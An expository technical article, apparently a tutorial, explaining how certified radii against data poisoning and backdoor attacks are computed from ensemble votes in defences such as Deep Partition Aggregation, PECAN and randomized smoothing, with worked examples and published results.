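# The certified radius: how it is computed from votes, what abstentions do to it, and how to compare it across defences

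## What a certified radius guarantees

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. It learns from a training set, a collection of labelled examples. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on how much an attacker must alter to change a single prediction. The idea comes from work on attackers who alter test images, and around 2020 researchers extended it to altered training data. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) described a defence against attackers who flip training labels, and *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) covered attackers who insert and delete whole examples.

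Suppose the operator of a spam filter retrains it every week on mail that users have marked as spam or legitimate. In an evasion attack, a spammer leaves the training alone and rewords a message until it gets through. The spammer changes only the test input, which is the message that the trained filter has to classify. In a poisoning attack, the spammer opens some accounts and marks spam as legitimate, so that next week's filter learns from false examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces poisoning in spam classification back to 2008. A backdoor attack needs access to both the training data and the test input. The spammer plants training messages that contain an odd phrase, called the trigger, and carry the label "legitimate", then puts the same phrase into real spam after the retraining.

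Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), who present *PECAN*, a certified defence against backdoors, describe the same attack on malware detectors. The attacker edits the most influential features of some harmless programs in the training set, then gives real malware the same feature values. The existing defences without proofs that they tested could not stop this attack even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, which is one reason to want a proof.

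### The formal statement

Write $D$ for the training set, $x$ for the test input and $A_D(x)$ for the label that $x$ gets from the model that algorithm $A$ produces out of $D$. The threat model, meaning the exact set of changes the attacker may make, has two parts. $S_r(D)$ is the set of all training sets within distance $r$ of $D$, and $\pi(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$. The prediction is robust at $r$ if

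$$\forall \tilde D \in S_r(D),\ \forall \tilde x \in \pi(x):\quad A_{\tilde D}(\tilde x) = A_D(x).$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which a given method can prove this statement. For poisoning without a trigger, $\pi(x)$ contains only $x$ itself. For a backdoor attack, it might contain every version of $x$ with at most $s$ features changed. Because of the two "for all" signs, the guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how cleverly they search.

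The guarantee does depend on other conditions. Training must be repeatable, because $A_D(x)$ only has a meaning if the same data always yield the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds. The attacker also must not be able to change the training code, which NIST lists as another route to a backdoor. And the proof takes the trigger budget $s$ as an input, so "radius 5" is incomplete without a statement of which triggers $\pi(x)$ allows. For roughly this reason, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, object to the single number and instead describe a region of attacker budgets: how many training examples change, how far each one's features move, how far its label moves, and how far the test input moves. These budgets interact. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten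 digits, their certified radius was much larger when each poisoned image could move by a distance of at most 1 than when it could move without limit, but this advantage almost disappeared when the limit was 2.

### Counting changes to a training set

The distance between two training sets is the size of their symmetric difference, that is, the number of examples that occur in one set but not in the other:

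$$|D \ominus \tilde D| = |D \setminus \tilde D| + |\tilde D \setminus D|.$$

If $D = \{a, b, c\}$, then inserting $d$ gives a distance of 1, and so does deleting $a$. Altering $b$ into $b'$ gives $\tilde D = \{a, b', c\}$. The distance is then 2, because $b$ is only in $D$ and $b'$ is only in $\tilde D$. Flipping a label also gives a distance of 2, since an example is an input together with its label. A radius of 2 therefore covers two insertions, two deletions, one of each, or a single alteration.

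The factor of 2 is there because altering one training example can affect two base classifiers. Levine and Feizi split the training set into parts by a hash of each example and train one base classifier per part. Altering an example can change its hash and move it to another part, which changes the training data for both parts' classifiers. When they defend against label flips only, they hash the input without its label, so the example stays in the same part and one flip counts as 1.

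Forgetting the factor of two at least doubles the number of altered examples a certificate appears to cover. Their general defence certifies at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against nine insertions or deletions, or only four altered images. EMBER, the malware data set that Zhang and colleagues use, has 600,000 training examples. An attacker who alters 0.1% of them changes 600 files, so a certificate against that attacker needs a radius of at least 1,200.

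Other papers count changes differently. Rose and Oprea let the attacker replace examples but not insert or delete them, and count each replacement as 1. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) leaves the choice of distance open and multiplies the distance by a factor that accounts for how many base classifiers one unit of change can affect.

### The smallest attack, and the bounds on either side of it

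Behind every prediction there is a true smallest successful attack,

$$r^{*} = \min\{\,|D \ominus \tilde D| : A_{\tilde D}(\tilde x) \neq A_D(x) \text{ for some } \tilde x \in \pi(x)\,\}.$$

The smallest number of changes that flips a prediction, $r^{*}$, is usually unknown. A certified radius $r$ bounds it from below, and an attack that succeeds with $a$ changes bounds it from above, so $r < r^{*} \le a$. The strict inequality is a common source of off-by-one errors, because some authors call $r^{*}$ the robustness and others $r^{*}-1$. An attack that fails with $a$ changes gives no bound, because an attack is a search procedure and a search can miss (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A loose proof can also fail to certify a prediction that is robust.

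Sometimes the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the example of a two-class linear classifier under evasion, where the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w^{\top}x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$ and no smaller change can alter the label. For large neural networks, they found that exact methods did not scale. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to give exact answers for poisoning, with a proof of robustness whenever the prediction is robust. Exact answers for poisoning will probably continue to require heavy computation. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove that even for linear classifiers and label flips, deciding whether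 the smallest attack falls below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

They instead compute lower and upper bounds on the fewest label flips an attacker needs. For the lower bound, they split the training set into pieces, find the exact minimum for each piece, and add up the minimums. The sum can't exceed the minimum for the whole set, because any classifier that works for the attacker on the whole set also works on each piece, where it needs at least that piece's minimum number of flips. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target input with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count how many original labels it gets wrong. Then they flip those labels and retrain. The bounds below are the average number of flipped labels across test inputs.

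| Data set | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Targets that took the attacker's label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter Recognition | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Digits Recognition | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Loan | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 | 93% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

The gaps are very large, and averages hide how much the bounds vary between inputs. On Census Income the median lower bound is 0, but the bound exceeds 500 for 5% of the test inputs. Gupta and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the training procedure, so the last column counts the flips after which *some* linear classifier fits the labels and gives the attacker's answer. Actual training may produce a different classifier. The same caveat applies to their most striking case, in which a handwritten 0 becomes a 4 after two label changes among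 more than a thousand training examples.

### A constant answer can be a wrong one

None of these bounds guarantees that a prediction is correct, because the definition compares the prediction under attack with the prediction without attack, not with the correct label.

The certified radius does not measure whether a prediction is correct, as an invented example shows. Eleven spam filters each learn from a separate slice of the training mail, and the majority decides. For a genuine message from a bank, ten filters vote "spam" and one votes "legitimate". Inserting or deleting one training message changes one slice and therefore at most one vote. After four such changes, at least six of the eleven votes are still for "spam", so the answer stands, but a fifth change could leave only five. The certified radius is therefore 4, even though the answer is wrong. Suppose a second genuine message gets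 six votes for "legitimate" and five for "spam". This answer is right, but its radius is 0 because one changed vote could overturn it.

Rosenfeld acknowledges that a certified answer can be wrong, but if it is, it would have been wrong without the attacker too. He argues that for a loan or parole decision this may be the better thing to know, since it rules out that somebody forced the outcome by tampering with the data. The argument needs one more step, because the operator's training set may already be poisoned and there is no clean copy to compare it with. The symmetric difference is the same in both directions, so the proof can start from the data at hand. Zhang and colleagues show that if the clean set lies within $r$ of the given one, and the given input is a permitted version of the clean input, then the prediction equals the one that clean data would have produced. The operator has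 to assume that the attacker stayed within $r$.

To account for correctness as well, papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate covers attacks of a stated size. This is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts it with empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly when the tester runs a fixed list of attacks. A new attack within the threat model can lower the empirical figure but not certified accuracy, which already covers every such attack.

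### Radius 0 and no certificate

When $r = 0$, the set $S_0(D)$ contains only $D$, so the formal statement becomes $A_D(\tilde x) = A_D(x)$ for every permitted $\tilde x$. For a defence against poisoning alone, where $\pi(x) = \{x\}$, this is trivially true because neither the training data nor the input changes. For a backdoor defence, it proves that no permitted trigger can change the prediction as long as the training data are clean, which is robustness to evasion.

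*PECAN* has a separate outcome, written as a diamond, for when the method cannot prove even that much. Suppose seven of the eleven filters vote "spam" on a message and four vote "legitimate", and the operator checks which votes are certain to survive every permitted trigger. If six of the "spam" votes pass, the other five filters could at worst all vote "legitimate", and "spam" would still win six to five. This is a certificate with radius 0, because one poisoned message could change one of those six votes. If only five pass, "spam" could lose five to six, so there is no certificate, even though the visible vote is still seven to four.

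An input can lack a certificate even when no attack exists, because Zhang and colleagues check each vote with an incomplete method, which can fail to certify a vote that no trigger could change. A radius of 0 is a proof of trigger resistance, so anyone who records a diamond (no certificate) as a 0 is claiming a proof that nobody has. Dropping the zeros as failures discards valid proofs.

### How certain the certificate is

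*Deep Partition Aggregation* and *PECAN* give deterministic certificates because their votes are exact counts and the radius follows from them by arithmetic. A probabilistic certificate relies on samples. Randomized smoothing estimates how often noisy copies of the data lead to each label, and the resulting radius is valid unless the sample was misleading. Cohen and colleagues cap the probability of returning an invalid radius at $\alpha = 0.001$, and Rose and Oprea use the same value. This probability concerns error in the defender's own sampling, not how often attacks succeed. For 10,000 test inputs, each with its own $\alpha$ of 0.001, the guarantee still permits up to ten false certificates on average. Sampling also limits how large a radius can be certified. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere has an infinite true radius, yet certifying a radius of four times the noise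 scale takes on the order of 100,000 samples. Against poisoning, every sample is a trained model, and Rose and Oprea train 10,000 of them for MNIST. Zhang and colleagues add that a probabilistic defence can reuse its models only for a fixed number of predictions, with a statistical correction, while a deterministic one can reuse them indefinitely. Randomized smoothing can also give a deterministic certificate in some cases, as Rosenfeld shows for a simple least-squares classifier by replacing the sampling with an analytical bound.

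### One input, a group of inputs, or an average

Older work used "certified defence" to mean a guarantee about average accuracy. Levine and Feizi cite Steinhardt and colleagues, who in 2017 guaranteed average accuracy on test data under poisoning, provided that the test data and the clean training data come from similar distributions. Such a guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, so a spam filter could keep 95% average accuracy under attack and still let through the one message the spammer cared about. A certified radius applies to a single message and needs no assumption about distributions, but it guarantees nothing about other messages.

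Adding up one-input certificates is valid but pessimistic, because it allows the attacker to poison the training set differently for each input, when a real attacker must use the same poisoned training set against all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses a collective certificate that takes this into account. The attacker gets a single budget of $K$ changes, and the certificate gives the smallest fraction of a fixed group of inputs that stays correct under any attack within that budget.

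## From vote counts to a radius when every classifier votes

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) computes a certified radius from vote counts with a few lines of arithmetic, and many later defences build on it. A poisoned example can affect only the one base classifier trained on it, so an attacker must poison many parts of the training set to overturn a large majority.

### Splitting the training set

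The defender chooses the number of parts, or partitions, $k$, and a hash function $h$, which turns any training example into a whole number. Example $t$ goes to the partition whose number is the remainder of $h(t)$ after division by $k$:

$$P_i = \{\,t \in D : h(t) \equiv i \pmod k\,\}.$$

For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With $k = 50$, an image whose pixels add up to 100,007 goes to partition 7. One base classifier is trained on each partition. At test time, all $k$ classifiers vote on the label of the input $x$, and $n_c$ is the number of votes for label $c$. The label with the most votes wins, and ties go to the label with the smaller number.

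The hash may depend only on the example itself, so that inserting one example leaves every other example in its partition. If the defender instead assigned examples by their order in the list, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2, and so on, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would move every later example to the next partition. All $k$ partitions would change, and possibly all $k$ votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* gives a more general version of the rule, in which an item's partition may depend on data that the attacker cannot change, but never on another item that the attacker can change.

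An attacker who knows the hash might still design examples that land in chosen partitions. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider this harder than some researchers have assumed. They propose a hash that is harder to manipulate, which takes a randomly weighted sum of the pixels modulo a large prime. The certificate holds with either hash because its proof already assumes that the attacker can choose which partitions to poison.

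Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged partition always gives the same vote. Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as the random seed for its model. Using one seed for all the models is just as valid, but it makes their mistakes more alike. In one MNIST experiment with 3,000 partitions, a shared seed lowered the accuracy of the vote from 93.90% to 91.60%, even though it slightly improved the individual models.

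Shared preprocessing can also break the separation between partitions. The published network that Levine and Feizi adapted for MNIST normalised its inputs with constants from the entire training set, even when it trained on a small subset. They changed it to compute the constants within each partition, because a single inserted image could otherwise have shifted the inputs of every model.

### The formula and its proof

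Let $c$ be the label that wins on the training set $D$, and let $c'$ be a rival. The margin of $c$ over $c'$ is

$$m_{c'} = n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c],$$

where the last term is 1 if the rival has the smaller number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. Label $c$ finishes ahead of $c'$ exactly when $m_{c'} \ge 0$. The runner-up is the rival with the smallest margin. Theorem 1 in Levine and Feizi's paper gives the certified radius as half of that smallest margin, rounded down:

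$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\min_{c' \ne c}\, m_{c'}}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The proof shows how the attacker's changes to the data affect the votes. Let $\tilde D$ be the poisoned training set and let $a = |D \ominus \tilde D|$ be the number of insertions and deletions.

1. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to one partition, so at most $a$ partitions have different contents.
2. A classifier whose partition is the same votes as it did before, so at most $a$ votes change.
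3. At worst for $c$, every changed vote leaves it, so $\tilde n_c \ge n_c - a$. At best for the rival, every changed vote goes to it, so $\tilde n_{c'} \le n_{c'} + a$.
4. Subtracting one from the other gives $\tilde m_{c'} \ge m_{c'} - 2a$.
5. Label $c$ therefore stays ahead of $c'$ whenever $2a \le m_{c'}$. This has to hold for every rival, so the smallest margin decides. Since $a$ is a whole number, $a \le m/2$ is the same condition as $a \le \lfloor m/2 \rfloor$, which is the formula.

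The margin is divided by 2 because moving a vote from the winner to the rival takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the rival. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that moving a vote from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the rival, closes the gap by only 1. Rounding down discards half a change. A margin of 11 gives a radius of 5, because six changes can move the margin by 12.

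Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote counts alone. The counts do not rule out the case where $r + 1$ of the winner's classifiers would each switch to the runner-up after a single change to their training data, and in that case $r + 1$ changes would defeat the winner. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe this as a worst-case assumption, and it's often pessimistic. In Wang and Feizi's experiments, DPA reduced the success of some simple attacks that used far more poisoned images than any certificate covered, partly because one poisoned image is often too little to change a model's vote. Proving a larger radius requires either information about the models themselves or a different voting rule.

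The theorem also assumes a fixed test input. If an attacker adds a trigger to the input, the certificate for the altered input guarantees only that poisoning did not change the answer to it. The trigger might also fool models trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi count DPA as a defence against backdoors, but they assume that the trigger fails without poisoned training data.

### A worked example with 25 votes

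Take 25 base classifiers that cast 16 votes for label 0, 6 for label 1 and 3 for label 2. The winner is label 0, which also wins every tie. Its margin over label 1 is $16 - 6 - 0 = 10$ and its margin over label 2 is $16 - 3 - 0 = 13$. Label 1 is the runner-up and the radius is $\lfloor 10/2 \rfloor = 5$. The attacker's cheapest route is to move votes directly from label 0 to label 1:

| Votes moved | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Result |
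|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6 | 3 | Label 0 wins |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 3 | Label 0 wins |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 3 | Label 0 wins the tie |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 3 | Label 1 wins |

An attacker gains less by changing votes for label 2 than by changing votes for label 0. Moving all three of label 2's votes to label 1 leaves label 0 ahead 16 to 9, while moving three of label 0's votes to label 1 leaves it ahead 13 to 9.

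If the 16 votes are instead for label 1 and the 6 for label 0, the gap is the same, but the winner loses ties. The margin is $16 - 6 - 1 = 9$ and the radius is 4, because five changes give 11 against 11 and label 0 wins the tie. Tie-breaking never changes a radius by more than 1, and it matters only when the gap in votes is even. With two labels and an odd number of classifiers, the gap is always odd, so the eleven spam filters needed no tie rule. A vote of ten to one has a gap of 9 and a radius of 4, whichever label would win a tie.

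The radius of 5 covers five insertions or deletions, but only two alterations.

### What DPA could certify

Levine and Feizi tested DPA with convolutional networks as the base classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certified size in the table is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data set | Partitions | Examples per partition (average) | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
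|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With 3,000 partitions of MNIST, each model is trained on about 20 handwritten digits and is wrong half of the time, yet the vote is right for 93% of the test images because the wrong votes scatter over nine other labels. They don't scatter evenly, though. An image with an average share of correct votes would get about 1,486 correct votes. If the remaining votes were spread evenly over the other nine labels, each label would get about 168 and the radius would be around 659, well above the actual median of 509. The comparison is rough because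 it sets an average against a median, but it fits Levine and Feizi's observation that the models share some of their mistakes.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the median certified radius is 9 insertions or deletions, only about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. Using 250 partitions makes much larger radii possible, but the median drops to 5, because the vote classifies only 55.65% of the test images correctly and nearly all of those must be certified to make up half of the test set. With 1,000 partitions there is no median, because the vote classifies fewer than half of the images correctly.

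Still, Levine and Feizi knew of no earlier certified defence against insertions and deletions, so these numbers are a starting point. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improved on them by training the base classifiers better, while keeping the same voting rule and proof.

### When the attacker can only flip labels

Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA) is Levine and Feizi's variant for cases where the defender can trust the inputs but not the labels, for instance when the images come from the defender's own camera but strangers label them. It sorts the images by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deals them out to the partitions in turn. Dealing by position is safe here because the attacker cannot insert or delete an image, so the order never changes. It would be unsafe in DPA, where one inserted example could move every later one to a different partition.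 A flipped label stays in its partition and affects only one base classifier, so the same proof applies, with $a$ as the number of flipped labels, and gives the same formula for the radius.

A hash that ignores the label would also work, but sorting makes the partitions almost equal in size. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, sorting raised the median certified size from 606 flips to 645.

The larger gain comes from the images. Since they are trustworthy, every base classifier can use all of them, as long as it sees only the labels in its own partition. Levine and Feizi first train a network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features. For MNIST, it learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. They train this network once and share it across the ensemble, which is safe because label flips cannot alter it. Each base classifier then learns to map the features to labels.

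| Data set | Partitions | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified label flips | Half the number of partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 500 |
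| GTSRB | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | 200 |

Rosenfeld's earlier defence reached a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a base classifier with 50 labels is right about three times as often in SS-DPA as in DPA, so much of the difficulty was in learning from so few images.

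Some of the medians in this table look one too high. With 50 partitions, a unanimous vote for label 0 has a radius of 25, but a unanimous vote for any other label has a margin of 49 and a radius of 24. Only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to label 0, so fewer than half of the test images can reach 25. The GTSRB medians with 50 and 100 partitions have the same problem. Perhaps the published figure is the smallest radius at which certified accuracy falls below one half. Whatever the cause, a difference of 1 between these medians and those from another source is not meaningful.

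### Choosing the number of partitions

The largest possible margin is $k$, when the vote is unanimous, so no radius can exceed $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$. A defender who wants a certificate against 100 insertions therefore needs at least 200 partitions. But each example goes to only one partition, so with 200 of them each model trains on a 200th of the data.

If $N$ is the size of the training set and $p_c$ and $p_{c'}$ are the winner's and the runner-up's shares of the vote, then, apart from ties and rounding,

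$$r \approx \frac{k\,(p_c - p_{c'})}{2} = \frac{N}{n} \cdot \frac{p_c - p_{c'}}{2}, \qquad n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

Doubling $k$ doubles the radius only if the winning class keeps the same lead, as a share of the votes, when each model trains on half as much data. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's median radius rises almost in proportion to $k$, from 25 with 50 partitions to 124 with 250, while DPA's falls far short of proportional growth.

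On harder tasks the trade-off can make the method nearly useless. Wang and Feizi applied DPA to a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on the full set was 52.53% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.92% with three partitions and to 18.29% with 16. With three partitions the largest possible radius is 1, so the defender gives up almost 17 percentage points of accuracy for protection against at most one inserted photograph. Wang and Feizi also made the networks narrower as $k$ grew, but this explains little of the loss. A single network as narrow as those in the four-partition ensemble reached 50.72% when trained on the full set, while the ensemble reached 32.06%.

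Voting cannot make up for this much missing data. A model trained on a third of the photographs was right 32.88% of the time, so the three-way vote added only 3 points. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest training one model on a small fraction of the data before choosing $k$, as a quick check of whether its accuracy is acceptable. Because the networks were narrower, all 16 models together took 2.9 hours to train, against 5.3 hours for the single large one, although they were several times slower at making predictions.

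With graphs, labelled data runs out even sooner. In Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes of node, 281 partitions would leave an average of four labelled nodes in each, fewer than one per class. With 80 partitions, the accuracy of the vote had already fallen close to 40%, against about 79% for a model trained without partitioning. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* adds labels within each partition by spreading the known ones to neighbouring nodes, training a model, and using its most confident predictions as further labels. Accuracy typically returns to between 70% and 80%. The certificate remains valid because no partition uses another's labels, so a flipped label can corrupt the added labels in its own partition but still changes only one vote.

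Models that learn from fewer examples allow larger radii. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding stronger data augmentation, which means training on distorted copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the base classifiers then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the number of partitions could double, and certified sizes roughly doubled. On GTSRB they more than tripled. Wang and colleagues also conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. They have proved this only for a few idealised tasks, but if it is true in general, DPA with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the optimum.

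Levine and Feizi's most extreme experiment comes close to $n = 1$. It distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, using 13,007 training images whose labels the attacker may flip. An algorithm first sorts the images into two clusters without using their labels. Each image then forms its own partition, and its label is a vote on which cluster contains the 1s. The resulting classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every test image has the same certified radius of 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of all the labels.

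## Four different things called abstention

In PECAN, a base classifier "abstains" when it has produced a label but the defender cannot prove that the label would stay the same under every permitted trigger. Other papers use the word for a classifier that casts no vote, a whole system that has too few samples to decide, or a whole system that suspects an attack. These affect a certificate differently, so a count like "7 abstentions" is hard to interpret without knowing who could supply the missing answers.

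| Name | What is missing | Who controls the missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified vote | A proof that one base classifier's vote survives every permitted trigger | The attacker, without poisoning anything |
| Null vote | A vote from one base classifier, for example because its confidence is low | Nobody, until the attacker reaches that classifier |
| Statistical abstention | Enough samples to support the system's answer | Chance, and the defender who chooses the number of samples |
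| Alarm | A label, which the system replaces with a warning | The system's alarm rule, which an attacker may be able to set off |

### The same 25 votes under two rules

Suppose that of 25 base classifiers, 11 vote for the winner, 5 for the runner-up and 2 for a third label, and the other 7 abstain.

If the 7 are uncertified votes, the proof has to allow for the possibility that some trigger switches all of them to the runner-up, which would then win 12 to 11 without any poisoned training examples. Zhang and colleagues build this worst case into PECAN's formula. PECAN partitions the training set as Deep Partition Aggregation does, then counts the certified votes for the winner ($N_1$), the certified votes for the runner-up ($N_2$) and all the uncertified votes ($N_3$). It takes $N_1 - N_2 - N_3$ as the margin and subtracts 1 if the runner-up wins ties. The radius is half the margin, rounded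 down, and a negative margin means no certificate. Here the margin is at most $11 - 5 - 7 = -1$, so there is no certificate.

Suppose that the 7 are null votes and that the attacker can poison the training data but cannot change the test input. A classifier whose partition is unchanged still abstains, just as an unchanged classifier in Deep Partition Aggregation still votes for the same label. Three insertions can move three votes from the winner to the runner-up and make the score 8 to 8, and a fourth can make it 7 to 9. The radius is therefore 3 if the winner wins ties and 2 if it loses them. Null votes, like votes for a third label, are less useful for the attacker to change. An attacker who changed only null votes would need seven insertions to win 12 to 11.

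The radius of 3 does not carry over to backdoor attacks. A trigger is part of the test input, so it reaches all 25 classifiers at once and might make an abstaining classifier confident enough to vote. To keep the benefit of an abstention, the defender would have to prove that the classifier stays below its confidence threshold under every permitted trigger. If the defender could prove this for 5 of the 7 abstaining classifiers, and the 18 visible votes were also certified, the attacker could turn only the other 2 abstentions into votes. The margin would be $11 - 5 - 2 = 4$, which gives a radius of 2 with a favourable tie rule.

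Zhang and colleagues also report an "abstention rate", which is the share of test inputs whose radius is too small to cover an attacker who alters $R$% of the training set. This rate is unrelated to the number of base classifiers that abstain, and it rises with $R$ even though the system still gives labels. On the EMBER malware data, one version of PECAN has 400 base classifiers, so its radius cannot exceed 200. An attacker who alters 0.02% of the training files changes 120 of them, and covering that attack requires a radius of 240. The abstention rate at that attack size is therefore 100%, because the radius is too small even for inputs on which all 400 classifiers agree and every vote is certified.

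### Null votes in a defence against stickers

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses null votes to defend image classifiers against patch attacks. The attacker may change every pixel inside one small square placed anywhere on the image, but does not poison the training data. This is a simple model of a sticker on a stop sign. The defence shows a neural network one narrow column of the image at a time and blanks out the rest with a code that differs from every real colour. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so there are 28 columns if columns at the edge wrap around. One network classifies all of them, and each column counts as a voter.

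The network gives every label a score, and a column votes for each label whose score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It may therefore vote for one label, for several, or for none. A column of width $s$ overlaps a patch of width $m$ in exactly $m + s - 1$ positions, so the patch can influence that many voters and no others. If $n_c$ is the number of columns that vote for label $c$, the prediction is safe when

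$$n_c \ge \max_{c' \ne c}\bigl[\,n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\,\bigr] + 2(m + s - 1).$$

The proof is the same as for Deep Partition Aggregation, with columns in place of partitions. A null column that the patch misses has the same pixels, so it still casts no vote. The certified size is a patch width instead of a number of training examples. With columns 2 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 6 of the 28 columns, so the winner needs a lead of 12. The lead of 6 in the 25-vote example would be enough for a patch that touches three columns, such as a 2-pixel patch with 2-pixel columns, provided the winner wins ties.

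Allowing null votes helps on MNIST because many columns near the edge of a digit are completely black. Suppose 15 columns vote for the correct label, 3 vote for a rival and 10 are black. If the black columns abstain, the lead is 12 and a 5-pixel patch cannot change the answer (again with a favourable tie rule). If the network must label every column and gives the black ones the same third label, the lead drops to 5 and the prediction is no longer certified against that patch.

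The next table gives results for Levine and Feizi's 5,000 MNIST validation images and a 5-pixel patch. "Forced" means that every column votes for its highest-scoring label, and "threshold" means $\theta = 0.3$.

| Column width | Accuracy, forced | Certified accuracy, forced | Accuracy, threshold | Certified accuracy, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.04% | 14.78% | 93.22% | 47.82% |
| 2 | 72.80% | 19.22% | 96.78% | 53.22% |
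| 4 | 85.46% | 19.86% | 97.92% | 32.98% |
| 6 | 95.42% | 22.20% | 98.30% | 21.52% |
| 9 | 98.48% | 17.28% | 98.82% | 8.16% |

With 2-pixel columns, the threshold raises certified accuracy from 19.22% to 53.22%. With columns of 6 pixels or more, it lowers certified accuracy, although ordinary accuracy still rises slightly. Wide columns are rarely blank, so there are fewer useless votes to remove. Perhaps the threshold then mostly discards low-confidence votes for the correct label or adds second votes for other labels. On CIFAR-10, the best result is 58.08% with a threshold and 57.36% without one. Levine and Feizi suggest that a strip of a natural photograph always contains some information.

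If too many votes are null, no prediction can be certified. When Levine and Feizi used square blocks of 3 by 3 pixels or smaller instead of columns, accuracy was 9.76% and certified accuracy was 0% at every threshold they tried. Probably every block abstained, every label tied at zero votes, and the tie rule returned label 0, which is correct for about a tenth of handwritten digits. With forced votes, accuracy and certified accuracy were both 10.80%, as one would expect if every block of every image received the same label. Such a classifier would be useless, but its correct answers would all be certified because no patch could change them.

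A null column is out of the attacker's reach only if the attack stays within the assumed patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about patch size and placement often fail in practice, for instance in medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlapping or spread over several regions. Two separate 5-pixel patches could touch 12 of the 28 columns, and the winner would then need a lead of 24.

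### When the system has too little evidence

Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, turns any classifier into a voting system by asking it about many noisy copies of the same input. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and the base classifier labels each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is by definition the most probable label under this noise. For a neural network nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the defender estimates them:

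1. Label a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Label a fresh and much larger set of $n$ copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability. The chance that the true probability lies below $p$ is at most $\alpha$.
4. If $p > 1/2$, return the candidate with the radius $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

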